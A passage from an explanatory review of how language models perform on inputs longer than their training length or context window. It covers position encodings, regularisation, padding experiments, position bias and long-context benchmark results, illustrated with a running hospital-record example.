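The method also works on existing models. SmolLM, with 360 million parameters, had been trained on 600 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. After RoPE was removed, it recovered over 95% of its ordinary performance within 5 billion tokens of further training. It then found 75% of planted facts in texts beyond its training length, compared with 48% using YaRN and none with RoPE unchanged. The gain was smaller for Llama 2 7B, whose average score on three long-document tasks rose from 20.0 to 26.1, compared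 with 21.9 for the best rescaling method.

### Attention designs trained at 8,192 tokens

Hu and colleagues also compared position encodings and attention designs in models of the same size. *Full attention* scores every earlier token. HiLS, a sparse design, divides the text into 64-token chunks and attends to at most 32 chunks plus the latest 512 tokens. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) also selects a fixed number of blocks, but scores them differently. HoPE is a variant of RoPE that keeps only the faster rotations. In this experiment, each rotation it kept completed at least two full turns within the training length.

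Each cell below gives the percentages correct for finding a single planted fact, finding one fact among several with different labels, and tracking a variable through a chain of assignments. Every score comes from 100 examples.

| Input (tokens) | HiLS with RoPE | HiLS with no encoding | HiLS with HoPE | Full attention with HoPE | NSA with HoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 / 65 / 53 | 99 / 91 / 77 | 100 / 91 / 73 | 100 / 99 / 54 | 89 / 58 / 33 |
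| 16,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 92 / 66 / 43 | 100 / 85 / 65 | 99 / 92 / 16 | 61 / 24 / 3 |
| 32,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 44 / 16 / 6 | 100 / 89 / 67 | 75 / 4 / 5 | 25 / 10 / 5 |
| 128,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 88 / 69 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 0 |
| 512,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 91 / 52 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Changing either the encoding or the attention design ruined the result. Full attention became diluted, as expected mathematically. When Hu and colleagues, without retraining the model, sharpened its attention in proportion to the logarithm of the position, its score for finding one fact among several at 32,000 tokens rose from 4% to 97%. NSA's attention stayed concentrated, but often on the wrong text. Its selector ranked the block with the planted fact first in 29% of cases at 8,000 tokens and 10% at 64,000, while HiLS with HoPE stayed at 95% or higher.

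Dropping the slow rotations does not always help so much. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model trained at about 2,000 tokens whose slowest remaining rotation repeated roughly every 1,987 tokens. It scored well at 4,000 tokens but had pronounced failures at 3,000. The failures were visible because the test covered 15 lengths in steps of 512 tokens, whereas a single test at twice the training length would have missed them.

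The HiLS model with no positional encoding failed differently. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average score rose from 82% to 89% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000. Over the same period, small diagnostic networks became better at predicting each token's absolute position from the model's internal state. The model had apparently learned to track position without an encoding and come to depend on patterns specific to its training length.

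### Overfitting to a length

A model *overfits* when further training improves it on examples like those in training but makes it worse on others. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues found in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (October 2026) that transformers overfit to length in this way. They trained 400-million-parameter models on 40 billion tokens, in sequences of about 2,000 tokens, and tested checkpoints throughout training. They replaced RoPE with an encoding designed for longer inputs, so unfamiliar RoPE angles cannot explain the results.

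One model was trained with *weight decay*, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step to discourage overfitting. Its performance beyond 2,000 tokens peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 steps and then declined. By the end of training, at 80,000 steps, it failed almost completely at twice the training length. Without weight decay, performance peaked later, at 44,000 steps. The score on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, was then 55% higher, but it fell to almost half its maximum by the end. Weight decay therefore speeds up the decline but isn't its only cause. Vasylenko and colleagues do not establish why it has this effect.

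*Dropout*, another safeguard against overfitting, had the opposite effect. At each training step, it sets a random share of a layer's values to zero and scales up the rest. Common software applies dropout just before a normalisation step, which adjusts the values to a standard overall size. Dropout increases that overall size, so normalisation shrinks the signal more during training than during use, when there is no dropout. By the formula that Vasylenko and colleagues derive, a dropout rate of 30% makes the average signal 16% weaker in training in the simplest case.

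Vasylenko and colleagues propose applying dropout after normalisation, which preserves the average of the values. A further correction, called VPAD, also preserves their spread. At 8,000 tokens, four times the training length, the VPAD model found a planted fact about half the time, compared with less than 30% with dropout after normalisation alone. According to Vasylenko and colleagues, the usual placement of dropout may also explain why an earlier study of integer addition found that dropout hurt extrapolation.

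Vasylenko and colleagues started with a version of SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, that had been trained at a length of 4,096 tokens. In the layers with RoPE, they limited attention to the latest 4,096 tokens so that no rotation angles outside the training range could arise. The remaining layers have no position encoding and could still attend to the whole text. They then trained several versions on another billion tokens at the same length.

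| Version of SmolLM3 | Planted fact, 8,000 tokens | Planted fact, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Limited attention, weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Limited attention, 30% dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| Limited attention, 30% VPAD | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

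Removing the unfamiliar angles did almost nothing on its own. With dropout, the model found the planted fact every time at 64 times its training length, but its average across all the RULER tasks had already fallen to about 25 at eight times the training length. It also scored about nine points lower within the original window. Lighter dropout lowered scores less inside the window but stopped working at shorter lengths. With VPAD at 10%, the planted-fact score fell to 57% at 16,000 tokens and to zero beyond that.

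On questions about long documents, the VPAD version scored 18.6 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 6.7 for the version with weight decay. This is an improvement, but the score is still far too low for reliable use on a medical record. A perfect score on finding a planted fact is weak evidence of how well a model will do on harder tasks at the same length.

### Recurrent models and unexplored states

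Recurrent models don't use RoPE, but they also fail past their training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu explain this with the *unexplored states hypothesis*. In training, the running state starts at zero for every sequence, so a model trained at 2,048 tokens only encounters states that 2,048 tokens or fewer can produce. Longer inputs lead to states it didn't encounter in training. In one small model of the Mamba-2 family, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

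One test of the hypothesis changed the state from which training sequences start. Random noise helped a 370-million-parameter model a little and larger ones not at all. Noise with the same average and spread as real final states let models of 370 and 780 million parameters generalise to longer texts, but not one of 1.3 billion. Starting from the actual final state of an unrelated text worked for all three within 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training. The closer the starting states were to real ones, the better the models generalised. The repaired models also tended to have larger states, so the size of the states alone did not explain the failure.

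This repair kept perplexity flat and also allowed retrieval from long texts. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token sequences with the matched noise, the 780-million-parameter model found a five-digit passkey in texts of 256,000 tokens with perfect accuracy. Overfitting to length appears here too, since an 85-million-parameter model trained at 1,024 tokens began to fail on longer texts only after more than 7.5 times the training that a standard formula recommends for its size.

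Vasylenko and colleagues found that dropout also helps recurrent models. With dropout, a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model went from 0% to 100% accuracy at retrieving a planted fact from 16,000-token texts, eight times its training length. Its average RULER score at that length rose only from 0.4 to about 13.

A newer family of models updates a small set of weights while processing text. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) compared several of these models, trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Prediction error in one design, LaCT, rose sharply immediately past that length on all six collections of text. Another design, E²-TTT, could still retrieve facts planted in texts well beyond that length.

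### Running totals at twice the training length

Finding a fact is easier than tracking one that changes. Suppose nurses rotate a patient's injections among five sites, numbered 0 to 4, and each entry records only how many sites to move on. Starting from site 0, entries of 2, 1, 0, 3 and 4 lead to sites 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. Working out the current site is addition modulo 5, and parity is the same task with two sites.

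Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained small models on such sums, with 2 to 100 possible states and up to 30 numbers per sequence. Some models learned from the final answer alone. Others learned to write out all the intermediate totals, either after reading the whole sequence (the usual *chain of thought*) or one at a time as they read each number.

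At twice the longest training length, the transformers scored at chance in every format, even on sums they had mastered at shorter lengths. This agrees with the result that C-RASP cannot express parity. Recurrent models were almost always perfect when they had learned to give each total immediately. With the usual chain of thought, they did little better than chance, probably because they had to recall the whole sequence from a fixed-size state.

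The transformers apparently failed because they had learned a separate solution for each length instead of one step that they could repeat. For sums modulo 5 with chain of thought, training a separate transformer for each length took 28% as many examples in total as training one transformer for all lengths. Recurrent models applied what they learned at one length to others, and did so most in the settings where they also generalised. These models were tiny and had no other training, so the result shows a weakness in the transformer design but can't be used to predict how often a commercial model would lose track of a dose.

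### How far the results apply to commercial models

Larger open models also fail beyond their training length, but sometimes more gradually than the many small models that collapse at twice that length. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba with a window of 256,000 tokens. Its RULER average was 74.7 at that length, 67.2 at 512,000 tokens and 26.8 at a million. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, with a window of 32,000, scored 61.2 at twice that length and 3.0 at four times. Llama 3 8B, with a window of 8,000, scored zero at 64,000.

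In the same tests, YaRN raised Qwen3-30B's score at a million tokens from 26.8 to 57.7, but cut its score at 256,000 from 74.7 to 62.2. A hospital that turned on YaRN for its longest records would therefore get worse answers on the shorter ones. Tang and colleagues' method, Jet-Long, adapts to each input and leaves RoPE unchanged within the original window. It scored 64.0 at a million tokens with no loss at 256,000.

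The bigger difference is that commercial developers train on long sequences. The finished version of SmolLM3 had a further 100 billion tokens of training and reached a training length of 64,000 tokens. On a test of learning from many examples in the input, it scored 78.2 at 64,000 tokens and 4.6 at 128,000. The best dropout version from Vasylenko and colleagues, trained at only 8,000 tokens, scored 72.8 and 74.1 at the same two lengths. Long training gave the better result at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, but not at 8,000 or 16,000, and it delayed the collapse to longer inputs without preventing it.

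Training a model at a given length does not guarantee good results at that length. In *Shuffle the Context*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on another 4 billion tokens in sequences of 64,000 tokens. The model averaged 85.2 on the RULER benchmark at 32,000 tokens but 57.3 at 64,000, and its accuracy depended on where the answer appeared in the text. When they also trained the model to give the same predictions after a random shift in some tokens' position numbers, the average at 64,000 rose to between 69 and 71.

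The exact multiples in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to commercial products. The result most likely to apply to those products is that accuracy can fall steeply somewhere past the training length, even when perplexity and scores on simple planted-fact tests look good.

None of these experiments included trap questions, so they measure how often a model loses facts, not how often it invents them. A model can lose a fact without inventing one. In several of Tang and colleagues' tests on the smallest Qwen3 model, at least 10% of the answers on texts longer than its window were blank. A blank answer is still a failure, but a clerk would notice it much more easily than an invented dose.

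## Experiments that change only the length of the input

Finished models can also lose accuracy on inputs that fit well inside their stated windows. It is hard to show that length is the cause, because longer tasks are usually harder too. A 300-page medical record contains more drugs, doses and contradictions than a 20-page one. Some benchmarks, covered in "Benchmark scores at increasing context lengths", have the same problem. Chroma cites Graphwalks, in which the model searches a network of linked codes that gets bigger as the input gets longer.

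Researchers therefore keep the question and the facts that answer it fixed, and vary only the surrounding text. With the hospital record, they would ask for the current dose given page 212 alone, then ask again with that page among 299 unrelated ones. The second version also requires the model to find the page, so the most careful experiments check whether it can.

### Padding problems with irrelevant text

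In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts of a short problem and its question. The problems were adding three variables from a list of 50, school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

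The main tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with context windows of 128,000 and 32,000 tokens. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama recited 97% of the exam questions perfectly, the same share as with no filler, but its accuracy in answering those questions fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

The paper reports drops of "13.9%–85%", measured in percentage points. The largest is Llama's fall from 96% to 11% on variable sums at 30,000 tokens, a relative loss of 89%. The 13.9-point drop is Mistral's fall from 54.1% to 40.2% on exam questions at 7,500 tokens, a relative loss of 26%. The range leaves out some smaller drops, such as Llama's 12.3 points on school maths at 30,000 tokens. Retrieval was not always perfect. Llama's rate of perfect recitation on the variable sums fell to 83%, but this change is far too small to explain an 85-point drop.

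Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction by replacing the essays with whitespace. Next, they moved the whitespace to the front so that the facts were right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but still counted its positions. The table gives the change in accuracy at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points. The starting accuracy shown is from the essay runs, and the other runs' starting accuracy differed from it by up to about six points.

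| Model and task | No filler (%) | Essays | Whitespace | Whitespace, facts beside question | Hidden filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, school maths | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, exam questions | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, programming | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
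| Mistral, school maths | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Putting the facts next to the question made most of the drops in performance smaller but never eliminated them. Du and colleagues concluded that length itself reduces performance, even without distraction or retrieval failure.

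Three commercial models held up much better, although Du and colleagues tested them only with whitespace. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right at every length, and at 30,000 tokens neither lost more than seven points on any task. Gemini's school-maths score rose by 6.2 points. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 67.6 points on the exam questions, falling to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so Claude probably failed many questions in some other way, such as by refusing to answer or using the wrong format. The consistently large drops therefore come from two small models released in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all three commercial models.

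### Length or competing text

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that length is the cause, at least when the task is to find a fact. Each test text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. Liu filled the rest of the text with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, gave the right code in at least 96% of tests at up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was other statements about secret codes, its accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to 11–21%.

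Most of that loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. The test is less fair than it looks, because nothing in the text shows which code is right and even a perfect reader would have to guess. At 32,000 tokens, the text contained about 50 rival codes for the river on average. Statements about the codes of other things did little harm in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, and Liu did not measure their effect separately in longer ones. The hospital record also contains conflicting doses, "40 mg" and "25 mg", but the order of its pages shows which is current.

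Liu's criticism of the hidden filler is stronger. Hidden filler creates a long gap in the position numbers, which a model never encounters in training, so the drop in accuracy it causes is not a fair measure of the effect of length. In two other models, 30,000 hidden tokens lowered exam scores by 11 to 18 points, much as Du and colleagues had found. But in the secret-code test, hiding the random numbers cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to 52% at 32,000 tokens, while leaving them visible barely lowered it.

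Whitespace can also affect accuracy for reasons other than length. The same model scored 59.1% on exam questions with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with as much whitespace. This weakens every result in the table except those with essays. The essay results show that ordinary irrelevant text can seriously harm a small model's performance, but the essays' content may distract the model, so these results cannot isolate the effect of length.

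Liu also measured how much attention reached the sentence with the code. Across 126,473 trials, this measure explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much confidence in the right code fell, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. This fits the softmax formula, which gives close rivals far more weight than unrelated text. Liu did not change the attention directly, so the result is a correlation.

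Two further experiments suggest that the harm need not grow with the amount of irrelevant text, although both used very short inputs. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models processed many separate items at once. Adding irrelevant text that lengthened each item from about 136 tokens to 326 made little difference to accuracy. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tested up to 300 tokens of irrelevant text and found that the drop in the right answer's score levelled off at about 50 tokens.

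### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma's July 2025 report is titled *Context rot*, a popular name for long-context degradation. Chroma sells retrieval software, which is more valuable if models handle long inputs badly, but it published the code for its tests. Newer versions have since replaced the models it tested. Chroma used YaRN to extend the context windows of the models from Alibaba's Qwen family to up to four times their original length, so the results for those models partly reflect poor length generalisation.

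In the main tests, Chroma planted a sentence that answered a question in essays or research papers of eight different lengths. Accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the planted sentence were less similar in meaning. Chroma also tested near-misses, which resemble the planted sentence but don't answer the question. When the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, for example, one near-miss gave the best advice from a college professor. A single near-miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the damage grew with the length of the text. All the models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and Chroma has no firm explanation for this.

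Chroma also asked models 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of the models did better with the short version. But the long version also contained some near-misses and required the model to find the relevant parts, so the gap combines the effects of length, search and near-misses. For the Claude models, much of the gap arose because they answered that the information was missing when it was there.

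In another test, models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word among the repetitions. Accuracy fell as the text grew, but the models also had to write more, so this test did not change only the length of the input. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found the same decline with strings of two symbols, and lower accuracy when the strings contained more repeated stretches. The C-RASP results predict this difficulty with repetition.

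### Where the evidence stands

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used information at the beginning or end of an input better than information in the middle. This well-known *lost in the middle* effect is now much weaker in some tests. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and tested five positions for the one containing the answer. In English, GPT-5.2's scores at its best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points, or about ten questions in 500, which could be due to chance. The gap was 6.8 points for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Chroma's planted-sentence test found no notable effect of position.

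The effect had not disappeared by October 2026, however. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin et al., 2026) compared Jev, a *decision model* that chooses from a fixed set of options instead of writing text, with two ordinary language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Each question depended on a single sentence within 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of text from books. All three models did worst when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%.

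DeepSeek-V4 had an English gap of only 2.7 points in the test with 20 documents, so the type of task probably matters. A whole document about the right subject may be easier to find than one sentence in a novel. *MGAL* (2026) also found that the effect depends on the task. The middle was the worst position in tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence.

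*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that the transformer design favours the beginning and end of a text even before training. But in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), further training on long texts greatly reduced one base model's weakness with the middle of a text. The design may create a bias that training mostly overcomes, which would explain why the effect varies so much between models.

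The position of the question also matters. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school-maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text. When the filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, all nine models scored between 86% and 100% with the problem at the end, even at 64,000 tokens. With the problem in the middle, MiMo-v2-Flash fell to 8% at 64,000 tokens. Three of the four newer models stayed within four points of their scores with the problem at the end.

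But when the filler was a list of unanswered maths questions, all four newer models lost 16 to 56 points in the middle position. Many of these failures may have little to do with arithmetic, because the five older models had often solved the wrong problem. In the middle position, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought every model to within four points of its end-position score. Each condition had only 50 problems, so small differences mean little. Still, the clerk should put the question after the record or repeat it there.

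### Less checking after irrelevant text

A long input can also change how a model reasons. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put text from Shakespeare's plays before difficult problems. They tested five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. All five wrote less, and most scored lower:

| Model | Olympiad maths, correct (%) | Reasoning tokens per maths problem | Science questions, correct (%) |
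|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 | 85.1 → 82.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 | 84.1 → 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 | 78.3 → 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 | 89.6 → 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 | 81.6 → 78.0 |

The chains of thought showed no confusion about the task and mentioned Shakespeare only briefly, if at all. In a closer analysis of an older model, Qwen3-32B, the irrelevant text shortened the reasoning before the first possible answer by 12% and the reasoning after it, where a model usually checks its work, by 36%.

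To confirm the cause, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of thought, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 46% of cases when the input included 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, compared with 21% when it contained only the problem. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text must have caused the difference. This is some of the best evidence that irrelevant text can do harm without competing with the answer.

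In a separate experiment on two of the models, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. This may be why *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) found almost no loss on an easier test. They gave gpt-oss-20b 100 arithmetic problems, twice each, after up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose. The share of wrong results stayed between 3.5% and 6.0% at all five lengths, and the data rule out a change of more than about four points.

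The same replies did much worse when checked for format. An instruction at the top of the input told the model to finish with the answer on a separate line in a set format. The share of replies without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. The number was still correct in 47 of those 51 replies, but software that looks for the line would have rejected all 51. Anchan and Sen suggest repeating the instruction beside the question, though they did not test this.

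### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues propose a simple remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant passages, then answers from those passages alone in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of that gain is unrelated to length, since the method also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler.

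GPT-4o gained much less. Its largest improvement on two sets of questions from the RULER benchmark was four points, and it gained nothing on the easier set at 128,000 tokens.

The clerk could ask for every passage that gives a dose of ostravidine, with page numbers, and paste those passages into a new conversation. The clerk can also check the quotations against the record. However, if the first answer omits page 212, the second will give 40 mg with no sign that anything is wrong.

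### Replacing long text with summaries

Summarising is a larger change, because the model continues from a short note instead of the original text. Anchan and Sen tested this on ledgers in which gpt-oss-20b had to update a balance after each transaction. Unlike the unrelated prose, the earlier entries mattered, because some transactions cancelled or released an amount from several steps before. Anchan and Sen excluded percentage fees, which carry over earlier mistakes, and answers that hit the token limit. The remaining errors rose from about 2% of transactions with less than 2,000 tokens of input to 60% at 36,000 to 45,000 tokens.

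A second version started a new conversation every five transactions, with a short note of the balance and recent amounts. It got the final balance right in 64 of 100 ledgers of 20 transactions each, compared with 49 for the version that kept the full history. With 100 transactions per ledger, it got 10 right and the full-history version got none.

Larger models seem to gain less from summaries but also lose little. In the NVIDIA study *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol summarise their progress whenever a conversation passed a set length, from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. On six benchmarks of long tasks, such as fixing software, Opus's scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4. Even with a summary after every action, neither model lost more than 3.3 points on two coding benchmarks.

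If the full history had been seriously hurting performance, removing it should have raised the scores more. But the histories were often short. On those two coding benchmarks, the median conversation without summaries reached only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about inputs close to a million tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since then.

Belcak and colleagues report gains of up to 40 points on long documents. The models searched the documents for relevant parts and read only those, and in most cases they rarely needed to summarise, so the gains are not mainly evidence that summarising helps. Some documents were longer than Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, so its gains may partly come from text that would not otherwise have fitted.

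Shorter inputs can also help by making a model work for longer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four leading models on long information searches. The models often gave up or gave uncertain, wrong answers long before the context window was full. Methods that shortened the context mainly made the models keep searching.

Any summary of limited size must eventually leave something out. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a long series of coin tosses, whose results cannot all be kept in a short summary. They suggest keeping the full history in a file that the model can search. A summary of the hospital record might keep the current dose of 25 mg but drop the starting dose of 40 mg, so the clerk still needs access to page 64.

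## Benchmark scores at increasing context lengths

Long-context benchmarks test models on questions with known answers at several input lengths. Unlike in the padding experiments, the task often grows with the input, so length alone may not explain a falling score. Scores also depend heavily on the type of question. One leading model of 2026 can copy out a requested passage almost perfectly from an input of nearly a million tokens. Others released a few months earlier do little better than guessing when they have to track changes through 512,000 tokens.

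### How the main tests work

The simplest test is the *needle in a haystack*. The tester plants a sentence such as "Ward 6 keeps its spare key in drawer 14" in a long text about something else, then asks the model where Ward 6 keeps its spare key. The model needs only that sentence to answer correctly.

RULER (2024) adds harder tasks, and testers can generate its inputs at any length. Eight of its 13 tasks are variations on the planted-fact test, so a good average can hide a serious weakness on the other five. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small open model to divide a long document among copies of itself, each working with at most 8,000 tokens. The table gives the model's scores on documents of 320,000 tokens.

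| RULER tasks | Miniature example | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts (8 tasks) | "The code for Oslo is 4821." What is the code for Oslo? | 100 |
| Variable tracing (1 task) | A = 12, B = A, C = B. Which variables equal 12? | 64 |
| Commonest words (2 tasks) | fig, oak, fig, elm, fig, oak. Which two words are commonest? | 18 and 93 |
| Questions about passages (2 tasks) | Which river runs through Nantes? (One passage among hundreds gives the answer.) | 60 and 80 |

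The average over all 13 tasks was 85.8%, which does not reveal the 18%. Each task had only five questions, so the individual scores are rough.

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) requires a model to tell similar passages apart. The input is a long, artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, and several of the requests are identical. In an example from Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context*, the model must reproduce the second poem about tapirs, preceded by a given string of random characters. The eight-needle version has eight identical requests, and only the order of the replies distinguishes the right one. The equivalent for the hospital record would be asking for the exact text of the sixth of eight letters to the same doctor.

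A program scores MRCR by measuring how closely the answer matches the correct text. An answer without the random string scores zero. A score of 96% is therefore an average similarity, not the share of questions a model got right. A model can earn some credit for copying the wrong poem if that poem shares text with the correct one.

GraphWalks fills the input with a network of one-way links between codes. Suppose the links are a→b, a→c, b→d, c→d and d→e. In a *parents* question, the model must list the codes that link directly to a given code. For d, these are b and c. In a *breadth-first search* question, it must list the codes a given number of steps from a starting code. For example, the only code exactly two steps from a is d. The search is harder because the model must find the codes at one step before it can look for their links to the next. The F1 score penalises both missing and extra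 codes. A model that answers the parents question with b alone has listed no wrong codes but only half of the correct ones, so its F1 is 67%.

OOLONG asks questions that depend on the whole text. Its synthetic part, OOLONG-synth, joins many short items from existing datasets into one document. A miniature version might contain three film reviews:

- Ana, 3 May: "Two hours I won't get back."
- Ben, 9 May: "A delight."
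- Ana, 2 June: "Dreadful."

The questions might be how many reviews are negative, who wrote most of them, or whether they were more common in May or June. The document doesn't label any review as negative, so the model has to judge each one and keep count, and missing a single review can change the answer.

### Reading an effective context length from the scores

Sandlund also gave whole documents to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with a window of a million tokens:

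| Input (tokens) | RULER (%) | OOLONG-synth (%) | OOLONG-synth, random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.4 | 71.8 | 22.6 |
| 20,000 | 93.8 | 66.6 | 22.5 |
| 40,000 | 95.4 | 60.0 | 18.4 |
| 80,000 | 95.4 | 53.9 | 18.1 |
| 160,000 | 92.9 | 55.6 | 19.1 |
| 320,000 | 95.4 | 47.9 | 16.1 |

At a threshold of 90%, GPT-5.4's effective context length on RULER is at least 320,000 tokens, because it scores 90% or higher even at that length, the longest tested. On OOLONG-synth, it has no effective context length at this threshold, because it scores below 90% even at 10,000 tokens.

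Lowering the threshold changes the OOLONG result enormously:

| Threshold | Effective length on OOLONG-synth (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 70% | 10,000 |
| 65% | 20,000 |
| 60% | 40,000 |
| 50% | 160,000 |
| 45% | At least 320,000 |

An effective length therefore means little without its task and threshold. It can also depend on how the tester treats a score that falls below the threshold and then recovers. With a threshold of 95% on RULER, GPT-5.4 passes at 10,000 tokens, fails at 20,000 and passes again at 320,000. Its effective length is 320,000 tokens if the longest pass counts, but 10,000 if the tester stops at the first failure.

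That dip is probably noise. Sandlund used 65 RULER questions at each length, so one wrong answer lowers the score by about 1.5 points. OOLONG-synth had only 30 questions per length, and a score near 50% could easily be nine points too high or too low. The general decline from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens is more trustworthy than the exact length at which the score crosses a threshold.

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) show in *LEAPS* that the effective length of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, also depends on the task. With a threshold of 65%, it is at least 128,000 tokens on planted facts, 64,000 on GraphWalks and 32,000 on MRCR with four needles.

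The effective length also depends on the system around the model. On OOLONG-synth, Sandlund's small model, which had extra training and read the document in pieces, scored 56.1% at 80,000 tokens, 46.4% at 160,000 and 47.0% at 320,000. Sandlund describes this as equal to GPT-5.4. The small model was nine points behind at 160,000 tokens, but 30 questions are too few to tell whether that difference is real. Without the extra training, and reading the whole document at once, the same model had already fallen to 38.8% at 40,000 tokens, compared with 53.5% for the trained version. The training included counting and search exercises on documents of up to 14,000 tokens, so the gain comes from both the training and the smaller pieces.

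### Recall at up to a million tokens

The best models now have very little trouble with recall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, gives these scores on version 2 of MRCR with eight needles:

| Input (tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8 | 96.3 |

In the longer range, the new model fell 3.7 points short of a perfect score, about a seventh of its predecessor's shortfall. Both figures are the models' best scores at any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who uses a cheaper setting may get worse results. Commenting on the release in *GPT-6 Astra*, Willison (2026) suggests that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long inputs. That is a fair reading for finding and copying a passage, but MRCR does not test whether a model can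 combine facts from many passages or keep a running total.

Models have more room to improve on GraphWalks. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports F1 scores at two context lengths. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards.

| GraphWalks task | Input (tokens) | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
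|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 256,000 | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents | 1 million | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search | 256,000 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
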